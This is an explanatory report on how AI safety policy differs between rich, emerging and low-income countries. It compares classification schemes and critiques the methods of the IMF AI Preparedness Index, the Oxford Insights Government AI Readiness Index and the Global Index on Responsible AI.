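# How AI safety policy differs between rich, emerging and low-income countries

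## Income groups, policy instruments and composite indices

AI safety policy consists of the laws, strategies, technical standards, tests and public bodies that governments use to try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Wealthy countries have most of these tools. Governments elsewhere mostly buy and use AI systems from other countries, and their own AI rules tend to be fewer and weaker. Several organisations publish scores that compare countries on AI, and officials, journalists and researchers use these scores to judge which countries are ready for the technology.

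The International Monetary Fund's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, a widely used score, measures how ready a country is to adopt AI. A country may score low because it lacks broadband, science graduates, research spending or a reliable postal service. None of the indicators records whether a country has a law on AI or a laboratory that can test a model, so a country's score is weak evidence of how good its safety policy is.

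*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scores 135 countries on how well their governments protect people from harm by AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, uses "governance readiness" to mean how prepared a country is for the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time and the agents that run on them). A country can be ready to use AI and well protected from it without taking part in standard-setting, which means deciding the technical specifications, legal models and test methods that others then follow.

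### Three ways of sorting countries

Any statement about "rich" and "poor" countries depends on the classification scheme. Three schemes are in common use, and they place some of the countries that matter most for AI in different groups.

The IMF groups economies for its forecasts using a classification it describes as "not based on strict criteria, economic or otherwise". Its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists 43 advanced economies, which have 14% of the world's people and 39% of its output, adjusted for local prices. The other 154 are emerging market and developing economies, including 58 low-income developing countries. These 58 have incomes per person below a set threshold, limited structural development, and too few financial links to the rest of the world for most observers to see them as emerging markets. The IMF's AI index uses the shorter labels "advanced economies", "emerging market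 economies" and "low-income countries". Income does not always decide which economies count as advanced. Poland and Hungary are high-income countries by the World Bank's measure but remain in the IMF's emerging group, while the IMF began counting Bulgaria as advanced after the country adopted the euro in January 2026.

The World Bank classifies countries only by gross national income per person, in dollars, with short-term swings in exchange rates smoothed out. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds in force from July 2026 to June 2027. A country is low-income if it had $1,175 or less per person in 2025, lower-middle-income up to $4,635, upper-middle-income up to $14,375, and high-income above that. Every year, the Bank adjusts the thresholds for inflation and reclassifies 218 economies.

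A country can change income group because its statisticians revised a figure. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) describes six countries that moved up a group in July 2026. Viet Nam and the Philippines moved up after several years of growth. Jordan moved up because a revision of its national accounts raised the estimated size of its economy by nearly 10%. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised income per person. These moves change the averages that researchers report for each income group even though they did not alter any country's AI policy, so comparisons between years need care.

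The third scheme, the United Nations division into developed and developing economies, is older and rests mostly on geography. In the *Country classification* of UNCTAD, the UN's trade body, the developing group broadly covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia without Israel, Japan and South Korea, and Oceania without Australia and New Zealand. The developed group consists of Europe, Northern America and those five exceptions. UN statisticians treat membership as a state's sovereign decision, so a country that grows rich can stay in the developing group. The Korea Times (2021) reported that when UNCTAD's board moved South Korea to the developed group in July 2021, it was the first such upgrade since the agency's founding in 1964. UNCTAD's *Trade and Development Foresights 2026* (2026) still carries a notice that the UN system has no established convention for the two terms.

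Adams and colleagues use the UN scheme to define the "Global South" (developing economies) and the "Global North" (developed ones). That is how Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Chile come to count as Global South in a major AI index although all three are high-income countries. For the World Bank's view of individual countries there is ACPE's *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a copy of the Bank's list that an American accreditor of pharmacy schools keeps for its own purposes. Side by side, the three schemes look like this:

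| Country | IMF | World Bank | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Emerging market | Upper-middle income | Developing (South) |
| Singapore | Advanced | High income | Developing (South) |
| Saudi Arabia | Emerging market | High income | Developing (South) |
| Chile | Emerging market | High income | Developing (South) |
| Poland | Emerging market | High income | Developed (North) |
| Moldova | Low-income | Upper-middle income | Developed (North) |
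| India | Emerging market | Lower-middle income | Developing (South) |
| Kenya | Low-income | Lower-middle income | Developing (South) |
| Rwanda | Low-income | Low income | Developing (South) |

Moldova is the oddest case. The IMF classifies it as low-income, the World Bank classifies it as upper-middle-income, and it counts as part of the Global North because it is in Europe. China is a bigger problem in practice, because a simple average over emerging market economies gives it the same weight as Tuvalu. China produces nearly 20% of world output by the IMF's price-adjusted measure, more than the United States, and several Chinese companies build frontier models.

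"Low-income" is the label most likely to mislead, because the IMF and the World Bank apply it to different sets of countries. The IMF's group has 58 members and a fifth of the world's people. The World Bank's has about two dozen members and, according to Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?*, less than a tenth of the world's people. Kenya and Nigeria are in the IMF's group but not the World Bank's. A finding about "low-income countries" under one definition therefore cannot simply confirm or refute a finding under the other.

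### What a government can adopt

A policy instrument is any tool a government uses to act on AI. Instruments differ in what they oblige anyone to do.

A national strategy sets out goals and sometimes funding. Kenya's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, for example, creates no duties for companies. A guideline gives advice on conduct. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, recommends practices that firms may adopt or ignore. Lawyers call such instruments soft law. A technical standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It is also voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract requires it.

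Binding instruments create duties that an authority can enforce. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and it provides for fines. Countries in the Global South also have binding rules. In a foreword to Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, cites Peru's broad AI law and Uruguay's narrower rules, which give platform workers the right to organise against the systems that manage them.

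Testing bodies work differently from strategies and laws. The UK's AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, examines advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Such public bodies are generally called "AI safety institutes", whatever their official names. Testing bodies matter most for alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A strategy can name alignment as a research priority, and a law can require developers to look for alignment failures, but finding out whether a particular model deceives its overseers takes people with the skill, computers and access to test it. Nobody has to act on the results unless a law or agreement attaches consequences to them.

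Counting policy instruments is a poor way to compare countries, because a framework may be non-binding or not acted on. Adams and colleagues recorded separately whether a government has a framework on a topic, whether it is binding, and whether the government has acted on it. About 27% of the countries have a framework that covers AI's effects on the environment, but 83% of those frameworks are non-binding. On children's rights, 55 countries have a framework, but the researchers found evidence of government action in only 27. The implementation gap on that topic, meaning the share of adopted frameworks with no evidence of government action, is about half.

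Governments can also act without a framework. On AI literacy, meaning public education about the technology, 71 countries have a framework but 106 show some activity, so at least 35 governments are active without one. An index that counted only policy documents would omit their activity.

The implementation figures are based on public evidence dated between November 2023 and September 2025. A ministry that trains inspectors but publishes nothing about it would look inactive, and a framework from the summer of 2025 had little time to produce results. The figures also do not measure whether policies are effective, because the index does not examine individual AI systems or the conduct of the companies that make them. The gap is therefore best read as a measure of publicly visible follow-through.

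### How many indicators become one score

A composite index turns many indicators into a single number. Its compilers choose the indicators, rescale them to a common range, weight them and combine them, usually by averaging. Each step involves a judgement that can change which country ranks higher.

The choice of indicators determines what the index can detect and what kind of evidence its score contains. The IMF combines hard data, such as broadband subscriptions, with surveys of perceptions, such as opinions on how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business. Two countries with identical laws could therefore receive different scores if respondents in one are more pessimistic.

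Rescaling is necessary because subscriptions per 100 people and points on a survey scale cannot be added together. The IMF uses a common formula:

rescaled value = (x − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Here x is the country's figure, and the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest figures in the sample. The weakest country gets 0, the strongest gets 1 and the rest fall in between. A value of 0.5 means a country is halfway between the weakest and the strongest, which may not be halfway to an adequate level.

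Suppose an index has two indicators. The first is broadband subscriptions per 100 people, which range from 0 to 50 across the sample. The second is the number of AI risks that enforceable rules cover, from 0 to 10. Country A has 40 subscriptions per 100 people and rules on 3 risks. Country B has 20 subscriptions and rules on 6.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband, rescaled | 0.80 | 0.40 |
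| Enforceable rules, rescaled | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Score with 25% on broadband, 75% on rules | 0.425 | 0.55 |

A leads when broadband and rules have equal weight, but B leads by a wider margin when rules have three quarters of the weight. A scores higher whenever broadband's weight is above 3/7, or about 43%, and B scores higher below that. No fact about the two countries can settle which weight is right, because the weight reflects how much the compiler cares about adoption relative to protection.

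Rescaling can also reverse the order. If a third country raises its subscriptions from 50 to 80 per 100 people, the top of the scale rises to 80. A's broadband value drops to 0.50 and B's to 0.25, and with equal weights A now scores 0.40 and B 0.425. B now ranks above A, although nothing changed in either country. For the same reason, a country's score can fall from one year to the next without anything there getting worse.

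Averaging lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, as A's broadband does for its weak rules. Some indices instead multiply the values and take a root (a geometric mean), which penalises countries with uneven scores. In the example, 0.8 × 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.6 both equal 0.24, so the two countries would tie on the original scale.

Equal weighting can also give individual indicators unequal influence. The IMF averages indicators within four pillars and then averages the pillars. Its infrastructure pillar lists ten indicators and its legal pillar only two entries, so each infrastructure indicator counts for 2.5% of the final score and each legal entry for 12.5%.

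If one country scores higher than another on every indicator in an index, no set of weights can reverse their order. The IMF recalculated its index with principal component analysis, which derives weights from how the indicators vary together, and reports equivalent results. That suggests its indicators mostly rise and fall together, as expected if richer countries have better networks, schools and courts. The broad pattern by income would then depend little on the weights. The weights matter more for countries ranked close together and for those with uneven profiles, such as a country with excellent broadband but no AI law.

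The IMF advises readers to use its index to find areas for improvement, not to rank countries, mainly because so many of its indicators record perceptions. Adams and colleagues publish scores, but they wrote most of their report in plain counts of countries and frameworks because turning evidence into points involves choices that readers may not be able to see.

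## Preparedness to use AI: the IMF and Oxford Insights indices

Two widely cited indices measure how ready countries are for AI, and both treat readiness mainly as the ability to use the technology and gain from it. The IMF's index covers the conditions for adopting AI across a whole economy. It leaves out leadership in inventing AI, which makes it easier to compare rich and poor countries on one scale. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that works for governments, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which measures a government's ability to use AI to benefit the public. This index also covers some of the harms AI can cause, so it contains more evidence about safety policy than the IMF's.

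### What the IMF index contains

The IMF's *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (January 2024) introduced the index and assessed 125 countries. Melina's *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (June 2024) presented an online dashboard that extended it to 174 economies.

The index's four pillars carry equal weight but differ greatly in how many entries they contain.

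| Pillar | Entries | Weight of each entry in the total | What the entries record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | 2.5% | Internet users, telephone and broadband subscriptions, cost of access, secure servers, postal reliability, mobile payments, online public services |
| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | 2.3% | Schooling, education spending, digital skills, science and engineering graduates, wage flexibility, retraining, social protection |
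| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | 4.2% | Research spending, publications and patents, credit to the private sector, trade barriers, movement of capital and people |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | 12.5% | Adaptability of the law to digital business; government effectiveness together with voice and accountability |

Some of these entries seem only distantly related to AI, but the IMF explains why it included them. Postal reliability counts because online shopping depends on deliveries and produces data for AI systems. Low tariffs count because they make foreign AI products easier to obtain. Wage flexibility counts because firms that set their own pay can adjust faster when AI changes the work.

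The entry on wages shows how the goals of adopting AI and protecting workers can conflict. A country with centralised bargaining between unions and employers scores lower on that entry than one where each firm sets its own pay, even though the IMF concedes that centralised bargaining can protect workers' rights and help with retraining.

Two other entries relate to protection. Secure internet servers help keep AI systems safe from intruders, and social protection supports people who lose their jobs. Neither concerns how an AI model behaves or who checks it.

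The IMF calls infrastructure and human capital "foundational" preparedness, and innovation and regulation "second-generation" preparedness. Its policy advice follows the same order. Melina advises emerging market and developing economies to invest in digital infrastructure and training. Advanced economies are advised to strengthen and coordinate their regulation to protect people from AI's risks and abuses.

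This order makes more sense for growth than for safety. A country with poor internet access will gain little from AI whatever its rules are. But people can use a foreign chatbot on a mobile phone, and a ministry or bank can buy a foreign system, long before the country has good infrastructure or enough graduates. AI may therefore cause harm while regulation is still a low priority for the government.

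### The regulation pillar

The fourth pillar of the IMF index, "regulation and ethics", uses two broad measures of law and governance rather than measures of AI rules. The first is a World Economic Forum survey of how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business models. The second combines ratings of government effectiveness with ratings of "voice and accountability", which roughly means how far citizens can choose their government and speak freely. The IMF includes these ratings because it considers good governance critical for regulating AI and overseeing its ethics.

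That is a reasonable assumption about what a government could do, but none of the index's 29 entries records whether a government has passed an AI law, given a regulator powers over AI or set up a safety institute. A strict new AI law would change a country's score only if it changed survey respondents' opinions. The score could even fall if respondents thought the law held back digital business.

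Suppose a country scores 0.5 on each of the other three pillars and 0.3 on regulation. Its total is

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.45

If its regulation score rises to 0.7, the total becomes

(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.55

The country could gain those ten points through better ratings for its civil service and the flexibility of its commercial law, without adopting any rules on AI. It could also reach 0.55 by raising infrastructure from 0.5 to 0.9 while regulation stays at 0.3. Readers who see only the total cannot tell which of these changes occurred.

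Because this pillar has so few entries, opinion also carries more weight in the index than its share of the entries. The IMF labels ten of the 29 entries as surveys of perceptions. If each entry counts equally within its pillar, those ten carry about 46% of the total weight, and the two entries on regulation account for more than half of that.

### Scores by country and income group

Singapore scores highest, at 0.80, followed by Denmark at 0.78 and the United States at 0.77, according to IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, an article on an Indian government website. China is 31st with 0.63, India 72nd with 0.49, Sri Lanka 92nd with 0.43 and Bangladesh 113th with 0.38. The article gives India's rank prominently, although the IMF advises against using the index to rank countries.

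*AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) gives average scores of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging market economies and 0.32 for low-income countries. Vota co-founded ICTworks, a website on technology in international development. The averages do not appear in the IMF's own note on the index, but they are plausible given the country scores, with India a little above the emerging market average and Singapore well above the advanced economy average.

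If the averages are right, poorer countries must be behind rich ones on several pillars, so regulation alone cannot explain the gap. Each pillar makes up a quarter of the total, so an economy at the emerging market average would have to gain 0.88 on a single pillar to reach the advanced economy average. The World Bank describes a similar pattern using its own income groups. High scores cluster in high-income countries, and most low- and middle-income economies fall well below the global median, although some do better than the sophistication of their exports would predict.

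Data are scarcest for some of the countries where the scores would be most useful. In December 2024 the IMF withdrew the overall scores of nine economies because they had data for less than 25% of the variables in at least one pillar. Afghanistan, Macao, the Maldives, Puerto Rico, São Tomé and Príncipe, South Sudan and Uzbekistan lacked data on innovation and economic integration. Somalia lacked data on human capital. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, lacked data on digital infrastructure, probably because most of that pillar's data come from the United Nations and its agencies, to which Taiwan does not belong.

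The 25% threshold is low enough that an economy could pass it with nine of the 29 entries: three on infrastructure, three on human capital, two on innovation and one on regulation. Two countries with similar scores may therefore have been assessed on very different amounts of evidence.

The scores also describe 2023, and the IMF's note lists no later year. The European Union had not yet adopted its AI Act then, and the first AI safety institutes were just opening, so even an index that measured AI regulation well would have had little to include.

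### How readers turn the scores into claims about safety

Reports on an AI adoption score can easily present it as a safety score. Export Finance Australia's *Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness* cites the IMF index as evidence that rich countries are better equipped both to gain from AI and to manage its risks. The export agency mainly means economic risks, namely new security threats to businesses, lost jobs and wider inequality. Melina also focuses on work, and estimates that AI could endanger 33% of jobs in advanced economies, 24% in emerging economies and 18% in low-income countries.

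The IMF index includes retraining and social protection, so it has some bearing on AI's risks to jobs and incomes. It has almost no bearing on whether a hospital's diagnostic system discriminates against some patients, or whether a powerful model helps someone build a weapon. Rich countries may well manage AI risks better, but the IMF scores support that claim only for risks to jobs and incomes.

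Vota cites the index for the claim that 48% of countries scored zero on national AI policies and 49% lack ethical guidelines. The IMF's list of indicators doesn't include AI policies or ethical guidelines, so these percentages must come from somewhere else. Vota also quotes Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, as saying that the world is most lacking in regulation and ethics. A low average on the regulation and ethics pillar would only weakly support her view, because rescaled scores show only how far most countries are behind the leader, not whether any country's rules are adequate for AI.

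### The Government AI Readiness Index

Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) wrote the 2025 edition of the Oxford Insights index, which scores 195 countries on 69 indicators. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. Iida, Rahim and colleagues thought this focus was too narrow because it missed the harms that governments have to limit, which is partly why the new edition also covers the government's role as a buyer, promoter and regulator of AI.

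The indicators form 14 dimensions and six pillars. The policy capacity pillar covers a national vision for AI, the resources behind it and international cooperation. AI infrastructure covers computing power, technical networks and data. Public sector adoption measures whether government offices test AI, expand what works and deliver services online. Development and diffusion covers the strength of the local AI industry, skilled workers, and the use of AI by firms, researchers and civil society.

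Governance and resilience are the two pillars closest to safety. A country scores well on governance if its government has clear principles for developing and using AI while protecting rights, applies them in its own offices, and helps others comply. Resilience concerns the social, economic and environmental problems that come with widespread AI, and includes monitoring new risks to national safety and security.

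The published totals fit weights of 25% each for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15% each for governance and public sector adoption, and 10% each for policy capacity and resilience. For the United States the sum is

0.10 × 92.50 + 0.25 × 91.77 + 0.15 × 82.50 + 0.15 × 92.87 + 0.25 × 88.16 + 0.10 × 78.28 = 88.37

which is within a hundredth of a point of the published 88.36. Half of a country's total therefore depends on its computing power, data, skills and AI industry, and a quarter on governance and resilience together. The table gives the top ten, with totals from these weights.

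| Rank | Country | Governance | Resilience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 82.5 | 78.3 | 88.4 |
| 2 | France | 90.0 | 88.6 | 80.8 |
| 3 | United Kingdom | 92.3 | 83.3 | 77.7 |
| 4 | Netherlands | 94.2 | 66.6 | 77.2 |
| 5 | South Korea | 90.7 | 82.7 | 76.9 |
| 6 | Germany | 91.2 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| 7 | Singapore | 78.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| 8 | China | 91.1 | 77.3 | 76.3 |
| 9 | Australia | 79.0 | 82.9 | 75.7 |
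| 10 | Norway | 94.0 | 77.5 | 74.8 |

The United States leads by more than seven points because of its infrastructure and AI industry. In this group, only Australia and Singapore score lower on governance. The countries ranked fourth to tenth are within two and a half points of each other, so small changes in the evidence or the weights could reorder them.

Iida and colleagues report averages by region:

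| Region | Average score |
|---|---|
| North America | 81.51 |
| Western Europe | 64.42 |
| Eastern Europe | 54.31 |
| East Asia | 50.32 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 45.51 |
| South and Central Asia | 42.08 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 35.20 |
| Pacific | 31.05 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 29.12 |

North America's average is hard to compare with those of regions that contain dozens of countries, because it covers only the United States and Canada. In the Pacific, Australia ranks ninth in the world, while most of the small island states rank below 130th. The World Bank classifies all of the top thirty countries as high-income except China, Brazil and India.

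### Countries with strong policy and a middling total

Four countries score a perfect 100 for policy capacity: Australia, Egypt, Serbia and the United Kingdom. Their overall ranks range from third to 52nd. Other countries' scores are similarly uneven.

| Country | Overall rank | Policy capacity | Governance | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3 | 100 | 92.3 | 83.3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 73 | 72.5 | 43.2 |
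| Switzerland | 26 | 39 | 89.2 | 59.8 |
| Serbia | 40 | 100 | 78.6 | 44.4 |
| Egypt | 52 | 100 | 67.5 | 61.1 |
| Kenya | 68 | 69 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| Rwanda | 74 | 73 | 78.8 | 55.6 |

Egypt's total is about 19 points below the United Kingdom's. More than 11 of those points come from lower scores for infrastructure and for development and diffusion, which a government cannot raise quickly by publishing a strategy. Switzerland, by contrast, scores poorly for policy capacity but ranks 26 places above Egypt because it has good infrastructure, skilled people and strong governance.

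Governance scores follow income less closely than total scores do. Rwanda, a low-income country by the World Bank's measure, scores slightly higher on governance than Singapore and about two points higher than Canada. Viet Nam (88.1) and the Philippines (83.3) score higher than the United States. These results show that some poorer countries govern AI too. However, Iida and colleagues wanted to credit governments that chose soft law as well as those that chose binding law, so a country can score high without placing legal duties on anyone.

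Some of this policy lacks substance in Africa. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 29 countries have an AI strategy or are writing one. Thirteen strategies include a commitment to monitor risks, but only four set out a detailed method for assessing them. Iida and colleagues name Namibia as the only country in the region with published ethics guidelines, yet its governance score of 52.9 is far below those of Rwanda, Nigeria and South Africa. Ethics guidelines evidently make up only a small part of what the pillar measures.

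AI safety institutes are relevant to a country's resilience ranking. Kenya ranks 68th overall but 18th on resilience, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. It is the only Sub-Saharan African member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which national bodies cooperate on testing. The Pacific ranks eighth overall but fifth on resilience, which Iida and colleagues attribute to the safety institutes and network membership that they credit to Australia and New Zealand.

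The resilience pillar also covers effects on jobs, society and the environment, so it is not a score for safety testing alone. Libya, for example, scores 47.6, which is higher than the United Arab Emirates, where a university has built an advanced reasoning model. This does not mean that Libya is better able to test such a model.

### Missing evidence, a correction and a new method

A government's score depends on how much researchers can find out about it. Iida and colleagues think their index probably understates China's abilities, because Chinese authorities disclose little about some government projects and researchers have limited access to data on where AI is used. China scores 49.0 for public sector adoption, by far the lowest in the top ten. If it had South Korea's 79.2 on that pillar, its total would rise by four and a half points and it would come third, just behind France.

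The same problem affects small and poor countries, whose ministries may publish less and whose documents may be harder to find. In August 2026, Oxford Insights invited governments to submit evidence for the index, which could fill gaps, although ministries with staff to spare will find it easier to prepare a good submission. The consultancy's clients include some of the governments it scores, such as those of Kenya and Bulgaria. This does not show that the scores are biased, but it is a reason for the underlying data to be public, and the firm offers the full dataset for download.

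Oxford Insights published its results in December 2025 with wrong scores and ranks, and issued a corrected report in January 2026. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the original ranks of China at sixth (corrected to eighth), South Korea at eighth (corrected to fifth) and the Philippines at 49th (corrected to 43rd). Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* lists Egypt at 51st, one place higher than in the corrected table.

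Some errors seem to remain after the correction. The January text still describes the Philippines as rising seven places, which fits its old rank of 49th but not its new one. It also gives Australia a score of 73.11, which would put the country below Canada in 12th place. Australia's pillar scores produce 75.7, which is consistent with its ranking of ninth. The tables are therefore a safer source than the text.

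Comparisons with earlier years are riskier still, because the method has changed. UCLA's *Data Critique* describes the 2024 edition as an average of 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars. The 2025 edition has a different research question, more indicators, six pillars and unequal weights. China's rise from 23rd to eighth and Spain's from 31st to 13th may reflect real progress, but the new method could account for much of either change. At the end of October 2026, the Oxford Insights website still listed the 2025 edition as the latest, so only one year of results was available under the new method.

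### What a new testing body would do to each score

If a government opened a well-funded institute to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, that would be a major step for safety policy, but no entry in the IMF index would record it. The country's score would change only if the institute happened to improve general opinions of the government.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), from the Chinese safety institute Beijing-AISI, has a separate category for national safety institutes, laboratories and consortiums in its assessment of how ready a country's institutions are. The omission is therefore a choice and not a limit of what an index can measure.

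The Government AI Readiness Index lies between the two. If the new institute raised a country's resilience score by 20 points, the country's total would rise by two points, because resilience has a weight of 10%. Chile would climb from 50th to 40th, because scores in the middle of the table are close together, while the United Kingdom would stay third. Either country could gain the same two points by raising its score for computing power, data and networks by eight points, so readers could not tell from a higher total whether safety had contributed to it.

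Preparedness to adopt AI may still help a government make AI safe. A testing institute needs engineers, computers and a competent civil service, and a country that scores badly on all three will struggle to run one. The IMF's pillars therefore cover some of the resources that safety policy requires. But a government can have these resources and not use them for safety, and wide adoption exposes more people to harm from faulty or misused systems.

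The United Arab Emirates ranks 19th overall, which reflects how much its government can do with AI. It has the world's second-highest score for public sector adoption, 97.3, and the fifth-highest for infrastructure, but its resilience score is slightly below Viet Nam's. For residents who depend on those public services, the resilience score may matter more than the overall rank.

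## Protection from harm: the Global Index on Responsible AI

The IMF and Oxford Insights indices mostly measure how well a country can use AI, while Adams and colleagues measure how far governments protect people from its harms. They call AI responsible if its design, use and governance respect human rights, keep people safe, include everyone and benefit the public. Most of their topics come from the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture.

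Here, protection means the laws, strategies, public bodies and programmes meant to prevent harm or help people who suffer it. The index does not count actual harms, such as wrongful arrests or refused benefits.

The index has five dimensions, each worth a fifth of the score.

| Dimension | AI policy topics | Background conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion and diversity | Gender equality, children's rights, cultural and linguistic diversity | Egalitarian democracy, cost of devices, gender gap in mobile internet |
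| Ethics and sustainability | Fairness, transparency, human oversight, environmental impact | Rule of law, low-carbon electricity |
| Labour and skills | Labour protections, retraining, AI literacy | Skills and literacy, labour rights |
| Trust and safety | Safety and security, redress, impact assessments, AI-facilitated misinformation and violence | Cybersecurity, data protection, data sharing, consumer protection, peace |
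| AI use in public service | Training of officials, disclosure of government algorithms, procurement | Civil society accountability, public services, access to information |

### Who gathered the evidence

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, publishes the index. The first edition covered 138 countries and jurisdictions, according to *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections* by IDRC, a Canadian body that funds development research and helped to pay for both editions. The second edition came out in Cape Town on 8 July 2026, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. It covers 135 countries and evidence up to September 2025.

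More than 160 researchers, reviewers and coordinators worked on the second edition. A researcher in each country looked for laws, strategies and programmes in the national languages, answered a questionnaire in English and saved copies of the sources. A coordinator or regional supervisor then checked the answers for omissions, a second reviewer assessed the evidence, and a central team compared answers across countries. They assessed 376 frameworks, 828 government programmes and 615 civil society initiatives. The saved sources are firmer evidence about AI policy than the opinion surveys in the IMF index, because readers can check the scores against them.

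Adams and colleagues included countries where they could recruit a suitable researcher or already had a partner organisation. Governments had no say in the selection, so none could opt out to avoid a bad score. But the countries are not a representative sample. Denmark, Sweden and Finland are missing, so Norway ranked first without being compared with these three Nordic neighbours. Russia, Iran and Türkiye are also missing.

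Like Oxford Insights, the publisher receives money from governments it scores. The British foreign ministry and Canada helped fund the second edition. The United Kingdom ranks seventh and Canada 25th. Nothing suggests that the funding affected these results, and the country data are free to download.

### How evidence becomes a score

The score combines three pillars. AI policy covers government frameworks and programmes. Civil society engagement covers what unions, charities and campaign groups do about AI, and whether governments give them a formal role. Enabling conditions are 15 measures that other organisations compile, most of which do not directly concern AI. A multiplier then lowers the score of any government with documented misuse of AI:

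score = (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × misuse multiplier

South Africa has no recorded misuse, so its multiplier is 1 and its score is

0.6 × 10.81 + 0.1 × 43.73 + 0.3 × 62.72 = 29.68

which puts it 77th. Almost two thirds of those points come from enabling conditions. Nigeria has much weaker enabling conditions (41.76) but a far higher AI policy score (51.18), and ranks 38th with 45.93.

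Members of the core team set the weights for the first edition by dividing 100 points among the pillars according to relevance and data quality. The 2026 weights follow the same reasoning. Civil society counts for only 10%, partly because data on it are harder to compare.

A country with no AI policy can still rank above some that have one. Kosovo scores 0 on the AI policy pillar but ranks 103rd, ahead of 32 other countries. Its score for enabling conditions is uncertain because it lacked data for seven of the 15 measures, and the compilers filled the gaps, mostly with averages from similar countries.

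For each of the 17 AI policy topics, a country can earn up to 22 points:

| Element | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Type of document | 12 |
| Applies across sectors | 1 |
| Consultation during drafting | 1 |
| Provisions for carrying it out | 1 |
| Coverage of the topic | 1 |
| Government programmes, two points each | 6 |

In the index, a guideline gets 7 points for its type and a draft gets 1. For kinds of document that can be either binding or non-binding, being binding adds only one point. A government programme adds two points, whether it is a regulator or a training course. If a government made its frameworks on all 17 topics binding and changed nothing else, its total would rise by at most 2.7 points out of 100.

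A law with full marks but no visible follow-up would earn 16 points on a topic. A guideline can earn at most 9, but three programmes would bring the total to 15. Readers therefore cannot tell from the overall score whether people have enforceable rights. The separate counts of binding and non-binding frameworks are a much better guide to that.

The averaging rule can also lower a government's framework score even though people have lost no protection. If researchers record two frameworks on a topic, the framework score is the mean of the two. A government that adds a 9-point guideline to a 16-point law would therefore lower its score from 16 to 12.5.

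### Documented misuse by governments

Researchers looked for seven kinds of government AI use that they consider unacceptable risks: biometric surveillance, misuse in policing and criminal justice, social scoring, cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons or use in armed conflict, and discriminatory public services. They recorded at most one case of each kind. One case lowers a country's score by 4%, two by 7%, three by 9%, and four or more by 10%.

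They found credible evidence of misuse in 35 countries, and more than half of it involved mass biometric surveillance. The published scores imply these multipliers:

| Country | Score before multiplier | Multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 77.2 | 0.90 | 69.5 |
| France | 75.6 | 0.93 | 70.3 |
| Norway | 75.3 | 1.00 | 75.3 |
| United States | 57.4 | 0.93 | 53.3 |
| China | 48.4 | 0.90 | 43.6 |
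| Saudi Arabia | 34.8 | 0.96 | 33.4 |
| Myanmar | 12.2 | 0.96 | 11.7 |

The multiplier decides which country comes first. Before it applies, the Netherlands leads with

0.6 × 76.50 + 0.1 × 57.89 + 0.3 × 85.15 = 77.23

and France is also slightly ahead of Norway. Afterwards Norway is first, France fourth and the Netherlands fifth.

Government misuse of AI is probably easier to discover in the Netherlands than in China or in Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021. That seems a likelier explanation for the Dutch score than that the Dutch government misuses AI as widely as China's, or more widely than Myanmar's. Dutch law gives the public access to government information, and the government keeps a public register of its algorithms. Adams and colleagues praise both measures, but this openness also helps researchers find the cases that lower a country's score.

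They acknowledge this bias, but argue that the variety of countries on the list shows that researchers can collect such evidence. The list includes Belarus, China and Saudi Arabia, so repressive governments do not always escape notice. Still, researchers recorded misuse in 18 of the 45 high-income countries but only one of the 18 low-income countries, Uganda. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, based on a survey of 60 economies, reports that governments at all income levels are innovating with AI, often through informal use. Low-income countries with no recorded misuse may therefore simply not have been examined closely.

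The multiplier also does not account for severity. A discriminatory welfare system and the use of AI in war each count as one case, however many people they harm. Since no government can lose more than 10% of its score, one that causes serious harm can still outrank one that causes none but has few policies.

### How firm the ranks are

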